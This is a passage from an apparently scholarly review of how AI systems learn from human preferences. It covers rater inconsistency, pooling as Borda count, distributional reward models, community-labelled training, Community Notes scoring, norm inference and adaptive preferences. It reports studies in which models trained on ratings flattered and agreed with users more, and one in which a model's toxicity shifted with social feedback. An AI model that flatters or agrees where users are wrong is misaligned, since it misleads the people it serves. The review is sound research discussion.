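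Other research also suggests that demographic labels only weakly predict individual judgments. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reviews attempts to predict people's ratings of text by giving a language model their demographics.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* describes studies in which demographic cues rarely brought a model's ratings closer to people's own. In these studies, individuals often differed more than groups did, and the text's difficulty and the rater's sensitivity explained more than demographics did.

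In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-written statements and four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as that person would. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

A group label can also be predictive for reasons unrelated to the group. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a larger dataset of people's choices between replies. Participants' traits helped only modestly to explain the models' performance on PRISM. On Community Alignment, the models did much worse with people who had at most a secondary education, unless those people's answers were in the training data.

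Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their command of English or the topics they discussed. The data can't show whether education or something about the second wave made their answers harder to predict. The pattern might reflect a difference in taste between social classes, but it could also be what Manski calls a correlated effect, produced by the wave.

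### People who disagree with themselves

Some of the variation in ratings comes from people who rate the same reply differently when they see it again. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same PRISM participant had rated both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

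Their appendix reports a much higher rate of conflict, 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. But comparing different models' replies to the same opening message would produce roughly that number of pairs, and people have good reason to score those replies differently. The 20% figure is therefore probably more reliable.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several problems that a developer could mistake for ordinary disagreement. One is that a person may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. They put the greeting in this category because it is hard to imagine a preference that could produce all three scores. Repeating a question can expose such answers, and the researchers recommend excluding them from the training data or giving them less weight.

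In other cases, people construct an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One participant scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Rewording the question can show how much such an opinion depends on the wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, one person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

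People may also have settled opinions but read the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found a similar problem in PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, but some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Filtering out inconsistent raters wouldn't solve this problem, but better questions would help.

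The categories are easier to define than to apply. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given an identical exchange clearly different scores. Largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, they attributed 25 cases to absent opinions and 14 to opinions constructed on the spot. They may have missed the influence of the other replies on the screen. Someone might reasonably give a greeting 10 beside three warmer ones and 100 beside three that made no sense. That person could have a consistent preference that depends on what else is available, as with Sen's apples.

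### Removing inconsistent raters

To see whether inconsistency affects what a system learns, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

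If someone's ratings of requests about self-harm have a variance of 200, and random sets of their ratings of the same size have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests.

People who were more consistent than average rated the requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the others did. This difference helps explain why removing the least consistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting from different groups.

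The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but it does not show that the remaining majority is closer to what people really think. Because the ratio does not compare answers to the same question, a careful rater who gives a mild request about self-harm a 30 and a dangerous one a 95 will have a higher ratio than someone who gives both 95, if their other ratings vary equally. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter.

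Some verdicts would also change if a developer removed raters at random. In a simulation with five raters per request, using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. A comparison with random halves would help show how much of the change was due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

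### Whether raters reward agreement

Ratings may also depend on whether a reply takes the user's side. In PRISM-X, models trained on people's ratings flattered and agreed with users more than models without that training. Participants rated such replies higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether human preference data reward agreement in general or mainly where the user is right.

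The researchers used a language model to grade replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement, and to classify each claim by the user as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to check. In a test on 299 examples, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human judges 92% of the time. The researchers then compared the replies people preferred with those they rejected in three datasets.

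| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining that they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties, where both replies agree equally, are most common in Community Alignment, perhaps because all the replies to a message there come from the same model. But ties don't explain the whole difference between the datasets. Without ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

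Some of this agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin in favour of agreement was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed much more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role may explain part of this. A member of the public choosing a reply to their own message may enjoy hearing that they were right to shout at their brother, while someone in a study of values may ask what a good adviser would say. This fits evidence that raters' answers depend on what they think their job is. But the datasets also differ in their raters, messages and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the role.

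### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies learn what people want mostly from what they do, such as replying to a post or lingering on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with asking people directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

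The algorithm chose tweets that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the most recent tweets, and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. A system that treated engagement as a revealed preference would have misjudged what these users said they wanted from political content.

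The researchers then reranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new top ten contained less anger and less hostility between political sides than the algorithm's selection. Almost all of the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

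Asking people what they want did not remove the influence of their political group and may have strengthened it, because participants had time to consider each tweet and still favoured their own side. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may be more willing to defend a preference for their own party than one for their own race.

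Another possible reason for the result is that people had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from, since Twitter's algorithm had supplied about half of the tweets. Someone who rejects an insulting tweet from a political opponent may still welcome a polite one. The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility without giving people more content from their own side, and it went against nobody's stated preferences. A developer who did the same would still be making a choice that users had not made for themselves.

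### Why weak prediction does not settle the matter

These results count against a simple version of the individual account, in which each person has a stable utility function that a system can learn from a few conversations. But noise, short histories and poor measures could also make individuals hard to predict, even without any group influence, so the results don't establish that preferences come from groups instead.

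Noise in people's choices limits how accurately any learner can predict them. Suppose a person chooses reply A over reply B 75% of the time. If they compare the replies twice, they will give the same answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Even a perfect model of their preferences would predict a single choice correctly only 75% of the time. Within a single session, PRISM-X participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time.

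Longer histories might help, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. When Chen and colleagues had at least five earlier conversations to learn from, knowing which models a person had liked raised accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 0.17-point loss to a 0.79-point gain. A company with years of a user's conversations might do much better.

The measures are also crude. A count of cautious phrases may not capture what someone means by safety, and labels such as "religious" or "aged 45 to 54" may not capture what a group expects of its members. But if demographic groups largely determined what people wanted, adding demographics should have improved the predictions. It did not, which is evidence against the oversocialised view that Wrong and Granovetter criticised.

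It is much weaker evidence against socially conditional preferences. If an office worker comes to prefer more formal emails because her colleagues write more formally, her age, religion and country stay the same, so they can't predict the change. In PRISM, it would look like noise. Chen and colleagues did find that the weight people gave to most features varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Some of that variation came from the request itself. For example, people rewarded length more when discussing controversial subjects.

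To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the same comparisons both within a setting and across settings. Suppose raters who compare two replies twice give the same answer 80% of the time when both answers are private, but only 65% of the time when a supervisor will see one of them. The 20% disagreement in private is the inconsistency to expect when the audience stays the same, and the further 15 percentage points would be evidence that the audience matters. If agreement stayed at 80%, the audience would probably have little effect on choices of that kind.

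## Learning methods that represent groups, viewpoints and norms

Few developers repeat comparisons across settings to find out what affects the answers. They usually pool everyone's answers, regardless of the rater's group, audience or instructions, and fit one score to each reply. These scores don't always match what most people prefer, and several newer methods try to keep some of the information that pooling loses.

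### What pooling does

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context affects people's answers, a standard reward model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair equally often.

Suppose 60% of raters rank reply A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

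| Reply | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.3 points above A, so they predict that people choose A over B only 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins.

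One could defend B as a compromise, since 40% of raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The influence of C is harder to defend. C is no rater's favourite, but it determines whether A or B wins, and it may be in the data only because an old version of the chatbot wrote it.

The same percentages could describe one rater whose ranking changes between work and home, and the reward model would still put B first.

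Borda count also rewards tactical answers. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B beats A and C only 40% of the time each, so its count falls to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6. Paid raters have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users could.

Comparisons also record which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications and is used mostly by those from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university in the United States. Suppose reading about it lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 points, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove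 that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these. They also warn that maximising average utility could let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that learners need ternary preferences, which involve three options, when they don't know how raters differ. If half of raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, raters split evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank B over A over C and the other half reverse that order. A developer who collects one comparison from each rater can't tell these two populations apart. Full rankings would distinguish them, because only the second population includes raters who put B first.

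### How one rater's answers affect other people

Pooling means that each rater helps to shape a system that everyone else will use. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measured the effect of one person's data on another's welfare. They describe each person by the weights they give to various features of a reply, and define welfare as how much better the system does, by that person's own weights, than choosing between replies at random. The effect of rater n on person m is then

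$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\text{all raters}) - U_m(\text{all raters except } n)$$

where U<sub>m</sub> is the welfare of person m. Economists call such an effect on someone else an externality.

Suppose three colleagues train an assistant that chooses between a formal and a casual email. Lena scores the formal email 2 points higher than the casual one, Max scores it 1 point higher and Pia scores it 2 points lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the formal email 88%, 73% and 12% of the time. An assistant trained on their pooled answers chooses it 58% of the time, the average of the three rates. Without Pia's answers, the average would be 81%.

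| | Welfare with Pia's data | Welfare without Pia's data | Effect of Pia's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.15 | 0.61 | −0.46 |
| Max | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.23 |
| Pia | −0.15 | −0.61 | +0.46 |

Each welfare figure is the person's score gap multiplied by how far the assistant's percentage is above 50%. For Lena, this is 2 × 0.08, or about 0.15 if the percentage is not rounded first. Pia would be better off with an assistant that chose by coin toss, although her data reduce her loss.

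Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the training questions resemble the ones people later ask, the pooled model gives each person the same average welfare as a system that picks a random rater for each question and chooses as that rater would. This holds when the model chooses between replies in proportion to the fitted probabilities. If the developer makes it always give the highest-scoring reply, the minority loses even its share of the answers.

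The researchers applied the method to 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Pooled training left some annotators worse off than random choices would have, and so did even the model with the highest total welfare. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for everyone and then maximising the total. This lowered average welfare, mostly because of the few people the minimum protected.

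However, the individual estimates are unreliable. Externalities estimated from separate halves of each annotator's comparisons had a correlation of only 0.39. The correlation was 0.90 in a dataset about allocating kidneys, which had about 480 comparisons per person instead of 57. Noise in the estimated weights can also make people look more different than they are, and so exaggerate how many lose out. A developer should therefore be slow to remove a rater because their answers seem to harm others.

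### Learning a spread of scores

The simplest remedy needs no new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

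where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. A large standard deviation suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the reply.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They removed the labels that showed which question each rater had answered, then measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between replies rather than from the spread within each reply's scores. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected that raters were using two different criteria.

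A developer can use the spread of scores to rank replies more cautiously. Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. The explanation might have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but harmful, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The explanation ranks higher by mean score. But if the developer ranks replies by the 1st percentile of their scores, the refusal ranks higher, at −0.2 against −2.7 for the explanation.

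Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with prompts written to trick chatbots. The last two rows below are for a version of the method that learns the probability of each of several possible scores.

| Training data and ranking method | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
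| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since learning the range and then using its mean made the results worse. The model trained on harmlessness alone made the fewest harmful choices but was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies.

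Distributional preference learning can detect disagreement but can't explain it. It also treats the scores of two replies as independent draws, although the same rater judges both. If half of raters love reply A and hate reply B, and the other half feel the opposite, it learns a wide range of scores for each reply. It could learn the same ranges for two replies that everyone finds hard to judge. A cautious developer would penalize all four replies for their wide ranges, so a chatbot trained this way might avoid honest answers on divisive subjects as well as dangerous answers.

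### Telling the model which community is judging

A developer who suspects that groups want different things can record which group each preference came from and give that information to the model. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) did this with Reddit, a website divided into thousands of forums whose members vote on each other's comments. Its dataset contains about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 forums on politics, gender, finance, history and science. In each pair, the preferred comment had at least twice as many votes as the other despite appearing later, so its lead wasn't just due to being seen first.

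They then trained Meta's Llama 2 in two stages, first to imitate the preferred comments and then to favour them over the rejected ones. In both stages, they put the forum's name before the question, so the model could learn that the same answer about immigration does well in a conservative forum and badly in a liberal one.

Adding the forum's name improved a reward model's predictions only slightly. Accuracy rose by between 0.1 percentage points for science and 1.2 for gender, from starting levels of 63% to 66%. The name had a larger effect on the language model's answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4 was asked which answer would get more votes in the forum, it chose the one from the model given the forum's name 55% to 62% of the time, over one from a model without it.

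To check that the model was using the forum's name, Kumar and colleagues replaced it with the name of a random forum on the same broad subject. If the name made no difference, answers written with the wrong name would win half the time against answers written with the right one. They won 41% of the time in politics, 44% in history and science, 46% in gender and 48% in finance. The right name mattered most in politics, where forums differ most obviously in values, and hardly at all in finance.

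GPT-4 had the forum's name when it judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers that fitted the forum's reputation. Human judgments gave the results some support. Across eight forums, judges preferred the model given the forum's name 46.5% of the time and the model without it 37.1% of the time; the rest were ties. The judges resembled the forums' members, but only 58% used the forum even occasionally. Their guesses about what members like could also reflect stereotypes.

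*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a newer system, predicts votes in 45 Reddit communities with 84.9% accuracy. This is not directly comparable with the earlier figures because the forums and comments differ. A standard reward model trained on the same data reached 80.9%, and adding information about when people posted raised this to 83.7%. Only the last 1.2 points came from the system's main innovation, measuring qualities such as politeness and sarcasm.

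The system learned from comments posted in 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% when Li and colleagues tested it on comments from January 2023. It had probably learned a lot about passing topics and jokes, since members' tastes could hardly have changed that much so quickly. A developer who relies on a community label would have to keep collecting new votes.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of what users prefer. Reddit users can often see how others have voted, so some may follow the crowd, as participants in Music Lab did. A forum also loses members who dislike its tone, which makes the remaining votes look more united. A model that learns to please a forum can also learn its bad habits. *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on reactions to Reddit conversations. The model became funnier and more engaging, but its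 toxicity and bias also shifted in line with those reactions.

### Separating viewpoint from quality

Sometimes a developer wants to know what people with opposing views can agree on. Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, was designed for this. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate how helpful they are, and the system looks for notes that people find helpful even when they usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

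$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a constant, i<sub>u</sub> is high for raters who are generous to every note, and i<sub>n</sub> is the note term. The rater's viewpoint is f<sub>u</sub> and the note's is f<sub>n</sub>. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign, so it accounts for people liking notes that suit their side. The system works out the viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without asking anyone about their politics. It decides whether to show a note using i<sub>n</sub>, which is what remains after accounting for raters' generosity and viewpoints.

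Suppose 80 left-wing raters and 20 right-wing raters judge two notes, and that 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The left gives the first note an average of 0.9 and the right gives it 0.1. Both sides give the second note 0.7. The first has the higher overall average, at 0.74. If the constant is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the model places the left at −1 and the right at 1, the formula gives:

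| | Left's rating | Right's rating | Average | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Second note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 |

The left's rating of the first note is 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9. That note's popularity comes entirely from its viewpoint, so the second note ranks higher.

The note term is the part of the rating that doesn't depend on viewpoint, but its value does depend on where the model puts zero on the viewpoint scale. If the model placed the left at −0.4 and the right at 1.6, the average rater would be at zero. The predicted ratings would be the same, but the first note's term would rise to 0.24 and that note would win. You can't tell from the ratings alone which scale is right. Community Notes picks one by penalising large terms when it fits the model, but anyone who borrows the formula needs to check where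 zero ends up.

To identify who usually agrees with whom, the method also needs many people to rate the same items and each person to rate many items. Few preference datasets meet these conditions. Even on X, the scoring penalises notes that have few ratings. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), this put a language model's notes at a disadvantage because they arrived later than human ones. Still, 13% of the model's notes earned helpful status, a higher rate than 85% of human writers achieved.

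Researchers have begun to use this feedback to improve language models. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how different kinds of users would rate a proposed note. The formula would turn those predictions into a note term, and training would adjust the language model to write notes with a higher term. Human raters would still decide which notes appear.

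A simpler approach uses predicted ratings only to choose among finished notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, in which a language model writes several new notes based on the existing ones on a post. A second model predicts how a varied jury of raters would judge them, and the system picks the note with the best predicted ratings. Contributors found Supernotes significantly more helpful than the best human notes.

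By September 2026, developers had used some of this feedback in training. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a version of the language model Grok trained on what people had previously found helpful. Another version, trained to predict whether a note would earn "helpful" status, screens out weak proposals. That status depends on the note term, so cross-viewpoint scoring now affects what an AI system writes, though less directly than if the note term were the reward.

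A high note term indicates broad approval, not accuracy. If one side rejects a true correction, the correction will score badly. A model trained to write notes that raise the note term could learn to state the truth in words that both sides accept, which would be useful. It could also learn to avoid correcting posts when one side is likely to reject the correction.

### Inferring shared norms from behaviour

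Unlike these methods, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) addresses why people in a community behave alike. Its simulated agents each pursue their own goals but assume that most others also follow a shared set of rules. A new agent that doesn't know the rules tries to infer them from what the others do, and especially from what they avoid doing even when it would benefit them.

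Suppose a visitor to a college sees people walking round a lawn, although crossing it would be quicker. She starts by thinking there is a 10% chance of a rule against crossing. She also thinks that 80% of people would cross if there were no rule, and 5% would cross if there were one. Bayes' rule tells her how to update her belief:

$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{no rule} \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{rule})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{no rule})} \times \frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{no rule})}$$

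After she sees three people walk round, the right-hand side is (0.95³ / 0.2³) × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 12, so she is 92% sure of the rule. If a fourth person then walks straight across, her confidence falls to 43%.

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, newcomers learned existing rules quickly in this way. Groups whose members began with different beliefs about the rules came to agree on them, and agents sustained rules for managing shared resources and rewarding those who did useful work for the group. An agent that has inferred a rule, unlike one that has copied behaviour, can apply it when pursuing a goal that nobody around it has.

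The inference depends on the learner having an accurate idea of what people want. If the visitor hasn't noticed that the lawn is muddy, she will think people are following a rule when they just want to keep their shoes clean. If nobody has any reason to cross, she will learn nothing. The reflection problem makes this harder, because people who behave alike may share circumstances rather than a norm. A learner in Riyadh could have correctly inferred that men expected disapproval if their wives went out to work, without discovering that the men overestimated each other's disapproval. The simulated agents also all reasoned in the way their designers specified, and real people may not.

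Real text adds another difficulty, because conversational norms are rarely as simple as a rule to keep off the grass. The Reddit system that Li and colleagues built is a step towards learning these more complex norms. A large language model rewrites comments to make them, for example, more or less polite, and smaller models learn to detect the difference. The system does this for nine features of social style, such as humour and formality, and ten broad values, such as tradition and achievement. It then learns how much weight to give each one when predicting a community's votes.

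The model gave the most weight to length and stimulation in a forum where historians answer questions, and to sarcasm and directness in one where people tell stories of following orders too literally. These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. In the history forum, the correlation between comment length and members' approval was only 0.12. The weights also reflect what earns votes, which may differ from what members expect of one another, and Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires those expectations.

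### Which social preferences each method can represent

The four approaches need different data and answer different questions.

| Method | Data it needs | What it can represent | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | Ordinary comparisons | Disagreement from any hidden cause | Avoids everything divisive |
| Community label | The group behind each judgment | Tastes and norms that differ between known groups | Treats members as alike |
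| Viewpoint and note terms | Many raters judging many of the same items | Approval that survives a division into camps | Marks down what one camp rejects |
| Norm inference | Behaviour, and an idea of what people want | Choices that depend on a shared rule | Mistakes habit or circumstance for a rule |

A range of scores is the best first step for a developer who doesn't know what is missing from the data. The range would widen if raters had different audiences, roles or identities, but it wouldn't show which of these was the cause. A developer who suspects a particular cause can test it by adding a label to the data. The label could record the rater's community, whether a supervisor was watching, or which instructions the rater had.

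Scoring by viewpoint handles the party loyalty in Cohen's experiments better than a label for the rater's party would, because it represents the text's side as well as the rater's. It would be less useful for the office worker who imitates her colleagues' emails, because only a method that tracks their behaviour can adjust when their writing changes.

In their usual form, all four methods miss preferences about relative standing. For example, if every applicant uses an assistant to polish their job application, the resulting loss doesn't show up in any one applicant's comparisons. It would appear only if someone asked applicants to compare whole situations, such as everyone using the assistant and nobody using it.

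### Stereotypes and fixed groups

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each community as if all its members agreed, because Reddit publishes only vote totals. They warn that it could teach a model stereotypes, shut people into echo chambers and alienate members who differ from the majority. For example, a conservative who supports stricter gun laws would get the answer that most members of a conservative forum like, and might get it because she had said which group she belongs to.

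In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) try to preserve disagreement within a group. Their model first chooses an opinion and then writes a reply expressing it. They train it to choose each opinion in proportion to how common that opinion is in the group, which requires survey data or something similar. They tested the method on synthetic conversations based on surveys from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Under standard training, the model increasingly favoured replies expressing the majority's opinion, even when the example called for the minority's. The new method brought the model's distribution of opinions closer to the survey results.

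A model that gives views in proportion to how common they are represents a group more fairly, but it doesn't necessarily serve the group's members. If 80% of a group hold one view and 20% hold another, a model that always gives the majority view matches 80% of users, while a proportional model matches 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²). People in the minority get their own view 20% of the time instead of never, and people in the majority get theirs 80% of the time instead of always. This trade-off suits a system that simulates public opinion but not a personal assistant.

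Another option is to drop group labels and infer each user's type from their choices instead of from a form they filled in. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that does this with a hidden variable for each user. The learner still needs enough choices from each person to infer their type, and personal histories in PRISM added very little to predictions.

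Fixed labels also work poorly for people who belong to several groups, such as the nurse who judges advice about fevers differently at work and at home. Communities change too, and members who become unhappy with a forum may start a new one. Community Notes avoids fixed labels by inferring viewpoints from ratings, but its single scale captures only one division. Suppose deaf users want captions described in more detail, hearing users find this tiresome, and each group is split evenly between left and right. The viewpoint term would not capture this disagreement, so the note term would be close to an ordinary average, which the larger group would dominate.

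### Views that never win broad support

Even when cross-viewpoint scoring works perfectly, it disadvantages views that are valuable to a minority but will never appeal to both sides. For example, a small religious group may want an assistant to explain its dietary rules as binding, while most other raters prefer an answer that presents them as optional. Training on broad approval would steadily make the assistant less likely to give the first answer, until it no longer did.

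*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewards a model for covering many distinct perspectives in one answer. A fairly small model trained this way scored higher on average than larger models that were only instructed to do this. The answer would include the religious group's view, but as one item in a list, which may not be much help to a member deciding what to cook. Someone also has to decide which perspectives to include.

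*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal. It looks for models that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. This rules out needless harm to a minority, but many models usually meet this condition, including some that satisfy very little of what the minority prefers.

The minimum welfare that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protects people more strongly, because it limits how badly the system can treat anyone. The developer has to choose the minimum and estimate each person's preferences well enough to know when the system has breached it. Unusual preferences are the hardest to estimate from a few comparisons, because the learner can't safely infer them from other people's choices.

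## Which social influences an AI system should follow

Even a perfect estimate of someone's preferences doesn't settle whether an AI system should act on them. Suppose Clara lives in a small town where most people disapprove of married women taking paid jobs. She trained as a bookkeeper before she married. She asks an AI assistant to help plan her year and tells it she doesn't want paid work. The assistant finds that a nearby library needs a part-time bookkeeper. It could leave the job out of the plan, mention it once, or keep encouraging her to apply.

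Clara could have many reasons for her answer. She may find bookkeeping dull, or want to be at home while her children are small. She may dread gossip, perhaps because she overestimates how many neighbours disapprove, as many of the men in Riyadh did. Her husband's parents may have threatened to stop helping with the children. Or she may have stopped wanting a job because she never thought she could have one. Most of these reasons involve other people, but few of us would want an assistant to treat love of her children and fear of gossip the same way.

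### Preferences that adapt to constraints

The philosopher Jon Elster discusses the last of these reasons in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if, without the person intending or noticing it, the preference adjusts to what they can get. He distinguishes this from deliberately changing one's aims, as when an injured runner takes up swimming.

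Adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have, are a problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Under such a theory, if the fox in Aesop's fable doesn't want the grapes, he loses nothing when he is kept from them. By the same reasoning, a town where women's ambitions are frustrated would improve if it raised girls to have no ambitions.

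In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in an Indian village who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this before a government programme raised the subject. Nussbaum concludes that we should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as whether they are satisfied. Her list of important capabilities includes the ability to seek work on equal terms with others. Clara could have this capability and still stay at home, so Nussbaum's view does not imply that Clara ought to take the job.

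In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against concluding too quickly that people living under constraint don't know what they want. A woman who gives up a job to keep her in-laws' help may know exactly what she is losing and have made the best bargain available. An outsider who dismisses her choice could leave her with neither the job nor the help. Khader would treat a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Even then, she wants aid workers to discuss it with the person before acting.

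People's choices under better conditions can provide some evidence of whether they had adapted their preferences to their constraints. For example, more Saudi women chose a job outside the home after learning that most men approved. The women who still chose to work from home may have preferred it, so their choice does not show that they had adapted.

### Filtering preferences before counting them

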